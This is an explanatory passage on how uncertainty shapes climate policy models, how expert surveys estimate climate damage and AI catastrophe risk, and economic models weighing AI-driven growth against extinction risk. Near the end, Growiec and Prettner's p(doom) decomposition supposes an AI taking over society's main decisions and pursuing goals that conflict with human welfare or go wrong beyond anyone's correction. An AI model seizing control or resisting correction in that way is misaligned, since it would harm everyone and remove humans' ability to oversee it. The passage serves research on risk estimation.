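### Precaution, insurance and learning

At the best level of emissions, the benefit of emitting a little more equals the expected harm. Lemoine and Rudik use this condition to separate the ways in which uncertainty affects policy. If h is the welfare lost from a little more warming next period, and w is the warming that a little more emissions would cause, then

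benefit = β × { E[h] × E[w] + Cov(h, w) + effect of emissions on learning }

Precaution comes from E[h], the average of h over the possible temperatures. If h rises at an increasing rate as the planet warms, E[h] is higher than h at the average temperature, so the planner cuts emissions more than if the average temperature were certain.

The insurance value of cutting emissions is the covariance between how much warming emissions cause and how much warming hurts. It is positive if emissions cause the most warming in the worlds where warming hurts the most. A high climate sensitivity would tend to increase both.

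A planner who expects to learn more about climate sensitivity has a reason to cut emissions more now, because the news may be bad and extra warming can leave less room to respond. But higher emissions also speed up learning, because they make the climate's response easier to measure. This is a reason to emit more, though it also makes the planner's beliefs next year more volatile, which lowers expected welfare if bad news does more harm than equally good news does good.

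Lemoine and Rudik measured these effects in a recursive version of DICE-2007 with uncertain climate feedbacks. The table gives the optimal tax in dollars per tonne of CO2 when the sensitivity happens to equal its expected value.

| What the planner knows | 2005 | 50 years later |
|---|---|---|
| The climate sensitivity | 7.80 | 23.25 |
| Only its probabilities, with no learning | 7.87 | 23.46 |
| Only its probabilities, with learning expected | 8.52 | 24.57 |

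Uncertainty without learning raises the 2005 tax by 1 percent, and uncertainty with learning raises it by 9 percent, so expecting to learn is not a reason to wait in this model. One-year precaution contributes little, because the climate responds so slowly that next year's temperature is fairly predictable. Most of the increase comes from how uncertainty changes welfare in later periods. The insurance effect is zero one step ahead, because DICE has no uncertainty about how much this year's emissions warm the next period. It is positive but very small two steps ahead.

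Other recursive models give different estimates of these effects. Lemoine and Rudik report that in one model, uncertainty about climate sensitivity greatly reduces optimal emissions and learning removes much of that reduction, while in two others the effects are small. The models differ in so many ways that Lemoine and Rudik could not tell why the results differ.

Which parameter is uncertain also matters. In a later recursive study by Crost and Traeger, as summarized by Lemoine and Rudik, uncertainty about the damage coefficient slightly raised optimal emissions, while uncertainty about the damage exponent lowered them by more. The first result depends on the form of DICE's damage function, which leaves a share 1/(1 + aT²) of output, where a is the damage coefficient and T is warming. As a rises, this share falls more and more slowly, so a wider spread of a around the same mean increases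 expected output.

### Growth risk and tipping points in DSICE

Climate sensitivity is a fixed number that people can gradually learn. Other risks are events that may or may not happen, and Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, built DSICE to study them. DSICE is a recursive extension of DICE-2007 with random shocks to productivity growth and a climate tipping point. In the basic version, as Cai sets it out, the chance of tipping in a given year is

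p = 1 − e^(−λ × (T − T*))

when the temperature T is above a safe level T*, and zero otherwise. The parameter λ sets how fast the hazard rate rises with warming. Once the climate has tipped, cooling the planet does not reverse the damage, which builds up over an uncertain time to an uncertain final level.

DSICE also replaces the planner's single η from DICE with Epstein–Zin preferences, which use one number for aversion to risk and another for reluctance to shift consumption between periods. Cai, Judd and Lontzek chose these numbers to match what investors seem willing to pay to avoid risk.

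With these preferences, the growth shocks raise the 2005 SCC by 65 percent, from about $37 to $61 per tonne of carbon (from $10 to $17 per tonne of CO2). In the benchmark with both growth shocks and a tipping point, the SCC is $125 per tonne of carbon, or $34 per tonne of CO2. Under other plausible assumptions about the tipping point, it is as high as $354 per tonne of carbon, or $97 per tonne of CO2. Each risk alone raises the SCC, but the SCC with both lies between the two separate results, so adding together the findings of studies that each examine one risk would overstate the total here.

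A recursive model also gives a range of future SCCs instead of one path. With growth shocks alone, the SCC in 2100 has a mean of $286 per tonne of carbon ($78 per tonne of CO2), a 10 percent chance of exceeding $700 ($191) and a 1 percent chance of exceeding $1,200 ($327). The mean is often close to the path from a model without risk, so a best-guess run can estimate the average fairly well but not show the chance that much stronger policy will be needed.

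### Five tipping points and a near-eightfold rise

The near-eightfold rise in the SCC from interacting tipping points comes from *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016). Cai, Lenton and Lontzek added five tipping points to a stochastic version of DICE-2013: reorganization of the Atlantic overturning circulation, disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a more persistent El Niño. The probabilities of these events, and the effect of each on the chance of the others, come from a survey of scientists.

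Each event eventually costs between 5 and 15 percent of world output, and all five together cost 38 percent. The expected loss is only 0.53 percent of output in 2100 and 1.89 percent in 2200, because the events are fairly unlikely and take a long time to unfold. The initial SCC still rises from $15 to $116 per tonne of CO2. The planner cuts 56 percent of emissions immediately, compared with about 18 percent in the baseline, and eliminates them by 2050. This lowers the chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 from 46 to 11 percent.

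The tipping points cause only part of the rise. The table shows the SCC in dollars per tonne of CO2 under each set of preferences.

| Preferences | No tipping points | Five tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 15 | 28 |
| Epstein–Zin | 36 | 116 |

With DICE's own preferences, the tipping points nearly double the SCC. This is close to the result of a rival study, in which three tipping points at most doubled the SCC, so the two studies disagree less than it appears from their headline figures.

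The change of preferences multiplies the SCC by 2.4 without tipping points and by 4.1 with them, mostly by lowering the discount rate. It reduces η from 1.45 to 0.67, which cuts the discount rate from 4.3 to 2.8 percent under Nordhaus's 2016 values for time preference and growth. Greater risk aversion has a smaller effect. When Cai and colleagues made the planner more willing to shift consumption over time but kept the standard link between that willingness and risk aversion, the SCC with tipping points was already $104. Raising risk aversion separately added only $12. Much of the near-eightfold rise therefore comes from the choice of discount rate, the subject of the old dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, as well as from the new treatment of risk.

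Interactions between tipping points add little to the initial SCC, which is $109 without them, but they matter more once one point has tipped. If the Greenland ice sheet begins to disintegrate, the Atlantic circulation becomes more likely to tip, so the SCC jumps. When the circulation tips, the SCC falls sharply, because emission cuts can no longer prevent the most damaging of the five events.

Varying the final damage and the speed of the transitions gives an SCC of $50 to $166 per tonne of CO2. Cai and colleagues call the damage figures the most debatable part of their model, since there is little research to base them on. They also fixed climate sensitivity at 2.9 °C.

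### What a recursive model can hold

Holding climate sensitivity fixed helped keep the problem solvable. Solving a recursive model means finding the best choice for every combination of its state variables, which are the facts the planner needs to choose well, such as capital, carbon in the air and temperature. With 10 grid points for each variable, a model with 4 variables has 10,000 combinations, one with 9 has a billion, and one with 16, like the five-tipping-point model, has 10 million billion. Efficient approximations avoid most of the grid, but Cai and colleagues still needed a few million processor-core hours on a supercomputer for their 2015 study of DSICE, which has 9 state variables.

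Learning makes the problem larger. In Lemoine and Rudik's model, the planner's belief about one uncertain input adds two state variables, the belief's mean and standard deviation. If PAGE2002 had a planner who learned about all 20 of its varying inputs in this way, the beliefs would add 40 state variables.

Modelers often respond by simplifying the climate. In 2010, Crost and Traeger dropped temperature and ocean carbon from the state variables, so warming in their model follows emissions without delay. This is a serious drawback when the timing of damage matters. *Pricing Climate Risk*, by Jensen and Traeger, instead derives a formula for the extra carbon price that risk justifies and corrects it with a figure from an ordinary run of DICE. In most scenarios, the result is within a few percent of a full recursive model's.

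Modelers currently have to choose between including many uncertainties and including a planner who responds to them. PAGE and FUND can vary dozens or hundreds of inputs but have no such planner, while recursive models have one but include only a few uncertainties. Lemoine and Rudik warn that studying one uncertainty at a time may severely understate the combined effect. In DSICE, however, two risks together had less effect than one of them alone.

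### Testing policies across a hundred models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) left learning out of their model so that they could include uncertainty about the equations themselves. They combined five socioeconomic scenarios, two climate models, two assumptions about when emissions can become negative, and five damage functions into 100 model structures. For each structure, they drew the uncertain parameters at random and found the open-loop policy with the highest expected welfare. They then tested each of the 100 policies in all 100 structures.

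A policy's regret in a given structure is the welfare it loses compared with the best policy for that structure. Rennels and colleagues used the minimax regret criterion, which selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. That policy eliminates CO2 emissions by 2050, and peak warming under it averages 2.2 °C across the structures. A policy that maximizes expected welfare, with every structure weighted equally, eliminates emissions nearly 30 years later.

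Emitting too much carbon, by about 500 billion tonnes (1,800 billion tonnes of CO2), causes on average four times as much regret as emitting too little by the same amount, and the largest regret is fifteen times as high. The worst cases mostly use a damage function in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the result depends heavily on whether that function should be included.

It is less clear that aversion to regret explains the 30 years. Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the lowest average regret, which also eliminates emissions by 2050. But if regret is measured in units of welfare, minimizing its equally weighted average is the same as maximizing average welfare, because the best attainable welfare in each structure is a constant. The policy with the lowest average regret should then be like the one with the highest average welfare. They may differ because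 the regret-based policies were chosen from only the 100 candidates, or because of the units the study used to measure regret.

### The case for minimax regret

In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) argues for minimax regret on the grounds that nobody has credible probabilities for rival models. He sees no good reason to give every model the same weight, which is also a choice of probabilities. He, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied the criterion to rival climate models in 2021 and added a range of discount rates in 2022. Rennels and colleagues report that the 2022 study supported a discount rate of 2 percent. Manski acknowledges that the study left out uncertainty about baseline emissions, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage function, and that it measured welfare by discounted world output, which ignores how income is distributed.

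Minimax regret does not always favor stronger policy. In the earlier example, where damage is either 1 × μ or 9 × μ percent of output, it gives a cut of 53 percent in a single period, slightly less than the 55 percent that maximizes expected welfare. The regrets there are fairly balanced, unlike those in the 100 models.

The main drawback of minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities. In the example, if the chance of high damage fell from 50 to 1 percent, the cut that maximizes expected welfare would drop to 21 percent, but the minimax-regret cut would stay at 53 percent. Ignoring the probabilities is reasonable if they are pure guesswork, but it discards useful information if there is evidence behind them. Someone also has to decide which models are plausible enough to include, and including a single extreme model can determine the policy.

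## Expert judgment as a source of probabilities, for climate and for AI

Unlike minimax regret, maximizing expected welfare requires probabilities. When there is too little data to estimate them, modelers use expert elicitation, a structured method of asking specialists for probabilities. Climate economists have done this since the early 1990s, and AI researchers have answered similar questions about catastrophe since 2016.

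### Nineteen experts and three climates

For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), Nordhaus interviewed ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. He asked them what share of its output the world would lose if it warmed by 3 °C by 2090, 6 °C by 2175, or 6 °C by 2090.

For 3 °C of warming by 2090, the best guesses ran from 0 to 21 percent, with a median of 1.9 and a mean of 3.6 percent. For 6 °C by the same year, they ran from 0.8 to 62 percent, with a median of 5.5 and a mean of 10.4 percent. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of the mainstream economists, who mostly trusted people to adapt.

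With a gap that wide, a group's combined estimate depends on who is in it. Suppose every economist expects a loss of 1 percent and every natural scientist expects 25 percent. A panel of ten economists and five scientists has a mean of 9 percent and a median of 1 percent. With five economists and ten scientists, the mean is 17 percent and the median is 25 percent.

Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, ran a Monte Carlo simulation using the full range of damage estimates, including outliers. The estimates of a few pessimists raise the average damage considerably, which strengthens the case for cutting emissions.

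### Later surveys on climate

In *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, Morgan and Keith (1995) asked 16 climate scientists about the climate itself. Most centered their estimates of climate sensitivity between about 2 and 4 °C, but one gave about 0.3 °C, with a very narrow range.

For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 climate scientists, all of whom named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. Although the experts all assumed the same path of greenhouse gases, some of their middle 50 percent ranges for warming by 2050 did not overlap. Most expected 20 more years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly. By 2021 the IPCC had halved the width of its likely range for climate sensitivity, so they were probably too pessimistic about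 their field's progress.

Surveys of economists have grown much larger. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research center at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals since 1994. Their mean estimate of the loss from 3 °C of warming by 2090 was about 10 percent of output, nearly three times the mean in Nordhaus's survey. For its 2021 survey, the institute invited 2,169 economists, and 34 percent answered (Institute for Policy Integrity 2021). People who worry about climate change may be more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it, and a larger sample does not correct for that.

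Howard and Sylvan (2016) proposed using such answers to set the uncertain inputs of IAMs. Pindyck wanted to bypass the models. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, he proposed asking experts how likely various losses of output are, whatever the cause, and how large a cut in emissions would avert the extreme ones. The average SCC is then

average SCC = present value of the expected loss averted / tonnes of emissions cut

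If cutting 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 would avert an expected loss of $100 trillion, the average SCC is $100 per tonne of CO2. In a later survey, Pindyck estimated the average SCC at $200 or more. The estimate fell to $80 to $100 when he removed outliers and kept only experts who were confident in their answers. Confidence is a weak reason to give an expert more weight, since confident experts are not necessarily accurate.

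In February 2026, the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, based on a survey of climate scientists (68 from 12 countries, according to Common Dreams). The report concludes that economic models increasingly understate the risk as the world warms toward and beyond 2 °C, because they miss extreme events and shocks that compound each other. Its foreword, as summarized in Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, also criticizes quadratic damage functions and the assumption that output will keep growing by 3 percent a year. The scientists are well placed to say which physical effects a model omits, but they have less expertise in how much those effects would reduce output, the question that divided Nordhaus's panel.

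### Asking for ranges and testing them

An interviewer usually asks for quantiles instead of a single best guess. The expert first gives a low value, with a 5 percent chance that the truth is below it, then a high value, with a 5 percent chance that the truth is above it, and finally a median. Starting with the extremes helps keep the expert from anchoring on a best guess and adding a small margin on each side.

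People still tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In typical experiments, 20 to 45 percent of true values fall outside ranges that should contain 98 percent of them. Interviewers can test for this with calibration questions, which are questions whose answers they know but the expert doesn't. If an expert gives 90 percent ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the truth. A well-calibrated expert would have 12 or fewer ranges contain the truth only about four times in 10,000.

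Some analysts weight experts by their performance on calibration questions. In a common version, devised by Roger Cooke, an expert's weight is a calibration score multiplied by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are. The second score prevents experts from earning a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. The method works best when the calibration questions resemble the real one, which is hard to arrange for an event that has never happened.

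Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, regards elicited probabilities as an addition to other evidence and is wary of combining the judgments of experts who disagree about how the world works. If one expert estimates 0.3 °C and another 3 °C, the average describes a climate that neither believes in. A modeler can instead run the analysis once for each view and see whether the policy changes.

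Millner, Calel and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty*, where they question the assumption that probabilities can capture what climate experts know. An expert who says 10 percent may have good evidence for that number or almost none, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### Three estimates and four answers

Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1 and 30 percent. The table shows what each pooling rule gives.

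| Pooling rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10.4% |
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 1.4% |
| Mean weighted 60, 30 and 10 percent | 3.4% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. Raising one estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent changes it by the same factor as raising that estimate from 1 to 10 percent, so very low estimates can pull it down sharply. If the lowest expert said 0.0001 percent instead, the geometric mean would fall to 0.14 percent, while the mean would hardly change. The mean is more sensitive to high estimates. If the highest expert said 60 percent, it would nearly double to 20.4 percent, while the geometric mean would rise only to 1.8 percent.

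The geometric mean also has a technical flaw, which is that the averaged probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it don't add up to 100 percent. The experts' probabilities of avoiding catastrophe are 99.9, 99 and 70 percent, and their geometric mean is 88.5 percent. Adding the 1.4 percent for catastrophe gives a total of 89.9 percent. Rescaling the two figures to add up to 100 percent gives a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe. Averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds and converting back to a probability gives the same result.

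The right way to combine the estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them has the right model, and each is equally likely to be the one who does, the probability of catastrophe is the mean of their estimates. If all three are making noisy estimates of the same number, and their errors tend to multiply it up or down, the geometric mean is usually closer. The median protects against a careless or extreme answer, but it ignores how far away the other answers are. Freeman and Groom raised a similar issue about the survey on discount rates.

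Whether expert estimates are summarized by their mean, geometric mean or median greatly affects how much spending is justified. With a λ of 100, Weitzman's formula for what people should give up to remove a life-ending risk gives 91 percent of consumption using the mean, 59 percent using the geometric mean and 50 percent using the median. Economists who use extinction risk as an input have to make a similar choice or assume values for the risk, as Charles Jones does with a range.

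### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes its 2016 survey, which 352 researchers answered (21 percent of those contacted). In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median respondent gave a 2 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

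In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

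AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the same question. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

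The median doubled while the mean rose by only two points. The doubling overstates the change in opinion because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents had already given at least 10 percent, depending on the question, so a small further shift was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

The sample has weaknesses. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got answers from about 10 percent of the addresses, and analyzed 1,580 responses. It invited people who had published at six academic venues, so it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The answers are also nearly two years old, and AI has progressed rapidly since then.

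A self-selected sample can give a very different result. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent. The question was slightly different, but who chose to attend probably explains much of the gap.

Adding respondents does not help much if they share the same errors. With n people whose errors have a correlation of r, the average is as accurate as one from

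n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. For 1,489 respondents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 10. In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 AI models by 33 developers. As the paper acknowledges, those answers are not independent judgments, because the models probably echo their training data, which include the published expert surveys.

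### How wording moves the answers

In 2023, some researchers answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question about AI advances of any kind. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but the narrower wording probably made respondents think of a particular danger.

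Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In 2016, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave a 50 percent chance that it would happen within 122 years. In the 2024 survey, the corresponding dates were 2042 and 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap between the answers to the two questions.

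Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about other things from day to day, but the result shows how much more prominent a danger becomes when people are asked about it directly.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 survey's framing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Even with better methods, the main question would still pose a difficulty for economists because it combines extinction with disempowerment, while a model that prices the catastrophe by the value of a statistical life requires the probability that people die.

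The word "catastrophic" can also mean very different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and revised their answers. According to the University of Queensland (2026), they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. In this study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

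If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. But they overlap, because one cyberattack could count under several headings. The combined figure could therefore be much lower. The study is more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating the total.

### When the two sides argued

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks. The participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts.

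The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, about an eighth as large. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the tournament's result as near 3 percent and leaves out the superforecasters' estimate.

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks of discussion, and the worried group finished with a median of about 20 percent and the skeptics with a median of about 0.12 percent. The two sides seem to differ more about what to assume when there is little evidence, such as how quickly the world can change and who has to prove their case, than about the facts. If they had differed mainly because each knew facts that the other lacked, sharing those facts should have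 brought them closer.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The next table compares the experts' median answers with earlier results.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
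|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Human-level AI turns out "extremely bad" | 2% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
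| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert attributes about 30 percent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and two-thirds if it is rapid. Part of the disagreement about risk may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

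A modeler who needs a hazard rate can derive one from the panel's forecasts for different dates. In the rapid case, the experts' medians are 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. These imply a hazard rate of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent afterward, so a constant rate would understate the danger in the next few decades.

### What the record can test

Climate forecasts can eventually be checked against data. In the 1970s, a panel convened by the US National Defense University forecast the climate to the year 2000, and Stewart and Glantz later criticized its methods in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting*. The panel thought little change was the most likely outcome, but thermometers have since recorded clear warming. There is less data on the damage warming causes. Economists can measure how heat affects harvests and deaths today, but nobody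 has observed a world economy at 3 °C of warming, let alone 6 °C.

AI experts have no past catastrophes of this kind to learn from. Their forecasts on nearer questions offer an indirect test of their judgment, and the results are not reassuring. In 2016, surveyed researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Had that forecast held, the December 2024 survey would have given 37 years, but it gave 18. Forecasts have also shifted later, as when researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019 and changed the date from 2062 to 2076.

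The tournament's participants also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts came closer, but predicting the pace of AI progress more accurately does not make someone right about its danger. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on near-term questions and beliefs about extinction.

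Some critics therefore reject these probabilities altogether. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. No single outcome can refute a 10 percent forecast, and nobody could score a forecast of extinction after it came true. But researchers can score the same person's other forecasts and check whether that person's answers contradict each other.

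Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said of AI extinction that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", yet called a 10 percent chance within a decade not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The defense of stating such a number is that a decision implies one anyway, and critics can at least dispute a number that has been stated. Suppose a government could remove a life-ending risk for 1 percent of consumption and declines. In Weitzman's formula with a λ of 100, declining makes sense only if the probability is below about 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000.

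## AI growth and extinction models with single-valued inputs

Weitzman's formula gives the share of consumption that people should give up to remove a life-ending risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked instead how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He used two small models with a single value for each input. He later published the paper in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

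### When to stop using AI

In the first model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year of use carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c_0 × e^(gT))

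where u is the utility of a year of life, c_0 is consumption today, and death has a utility of zero. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, with v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Population and the discount rate multiply both sides, so they cancel. Society should stop when v reaches g/δ.

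Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people grow richer, and the elasticity of marginal utility, η, determines how fast. To raise v from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold if η is 1, but only by 57 percent if η is 2. The table shows the best choice when AI brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction.

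| η | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. This is below 6, so at every η in the table society should never start. Jones calls both risk values "completely made up".

The rule also gives different answers for rich and poor people. At a yearly risk of 2 percent and an η of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of only 2.5 and would want about five years of AI, while the average American would want none.

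### Bounded utility and longer lives

The second model spreads growth over time and treats extinction as a one-off risk when society adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile, rather than assuming a value for the risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction, in percent.

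| η | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10%, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 57.2 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

The second column describes a singularity, in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. With an η of 2, even that is worth only a 7.1 percent risk, because utility has an upper limit. Jones's utility function is

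u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

When η is 2, he sets ū to 7 so that v is 6 today. With today's consumption as 1, utility is 6 now and can never exceed 7, so infinite consumption adds only a sixth to the value of a year of life. If people would otherwise stay as rich as they are today, they should accept a risk of up to 1 in 7, or 14.3 percent, for that gain. But ordinary growth would provide half of the gain's present value anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

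The benefit of longer lives has no such limit. Jones discounts future welfare at the mortality rate plus 1 percent a year, which already allows for births. Halving mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the total rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the present value of all future years of life by a third. That gain alone would justify an extinction risk of about 25 percent. Extinction and ordinary mortality both take away years of life, so a cut in mortality can directly offset a risk of extinction.

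A lower discount rate widens the gap between the risks that the two kinds of gain justify. When Jones lowered the rate by 1.45 percentage points, the acceptable risk for a singularity with an η of 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without longer lives, and rose from 30 to 91 percent with them. The 91 percent figure is fragile because halving mortality leaves a total discount rate of only 0.05 percent, which makes the future almost infinitely valuable. Jones also gives an example with a constant number of births, a fixed lifespan and no discounting, in which doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

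Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He also leaves out safety research, which could make it better to wait.

### An extension and its coding error

The first model has no growth except from AI. In an online post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden (2024) let the economy grow by 2 percent a year while AI is off and spread the risk over time. With η just above 1, growth of 10 percent while AI is on and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the optimal length of AI use fell from 37 to 15 years.

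Houlden also calculated how long society should pause AI if each year of waiting lowers the later risk by about 10 or 20 percent. His original table listed no pause as optimal in some cases. In August 2025 he added a note that his code had found local optima instead of global ones, and that the corrected code gives a pause in cases where the table had shown none. A local optimum is better only than nearby choices, so if a short pause does more harm than good but a long one is worthwhile, a search that starts from no pause can stop there. Readers can't see such an error in a table of results, but they can find it in the code, which Houlden had published.

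### Four steps to doom

Jones's second model has one danger, at the moment of adoption. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also considered dangers that come later. The title uses a popular shorthand for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. They split it into four parts:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Here p1 is the chance that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than humans, and p2 is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions in society. The third probability, p3, is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they do not, p4 is the chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Setting all four at 50 percent gives a p(doom) of 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates of the four parts, so they chose illustrative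 values.

They assume that growth can explode only after an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Society therefore cannot get the explosive growth without the danger. Their preferred inputs are an η of 1.5, a discount rate on welfare of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year with AI compared with 1.75 percent without it. With these inputs, society should accept AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table beside it shows 0.28.) If extinction is certain but delayed, society should accept AI only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. With an η of 1, the limits are 45 percent and 42 years.

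The 0.28 percent is far below Jones's results, mainly because of the value that Growiec and Prettner implicitly put on life. They set utility to zero at subsistence consumption and did not fit the value of life to evidence on how people value their lives. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. The 47,000 looks like average American consumption in dollars per year, which would put subsistence at $1 a year.

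At an η of 1.5, people that far above subsistence already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so growth can add almost no utility. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's models. Using Jones's value and leaving the other inputs unchanged would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

### What people would pay to remove the risk

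Growiec and Prettner also calculated the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to make AI safe. They did this only for an η of 1, because at higher values people would give up almost everything or reject AI altogether. For an immediate extinction risk p, their method gives

share = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/ρ))

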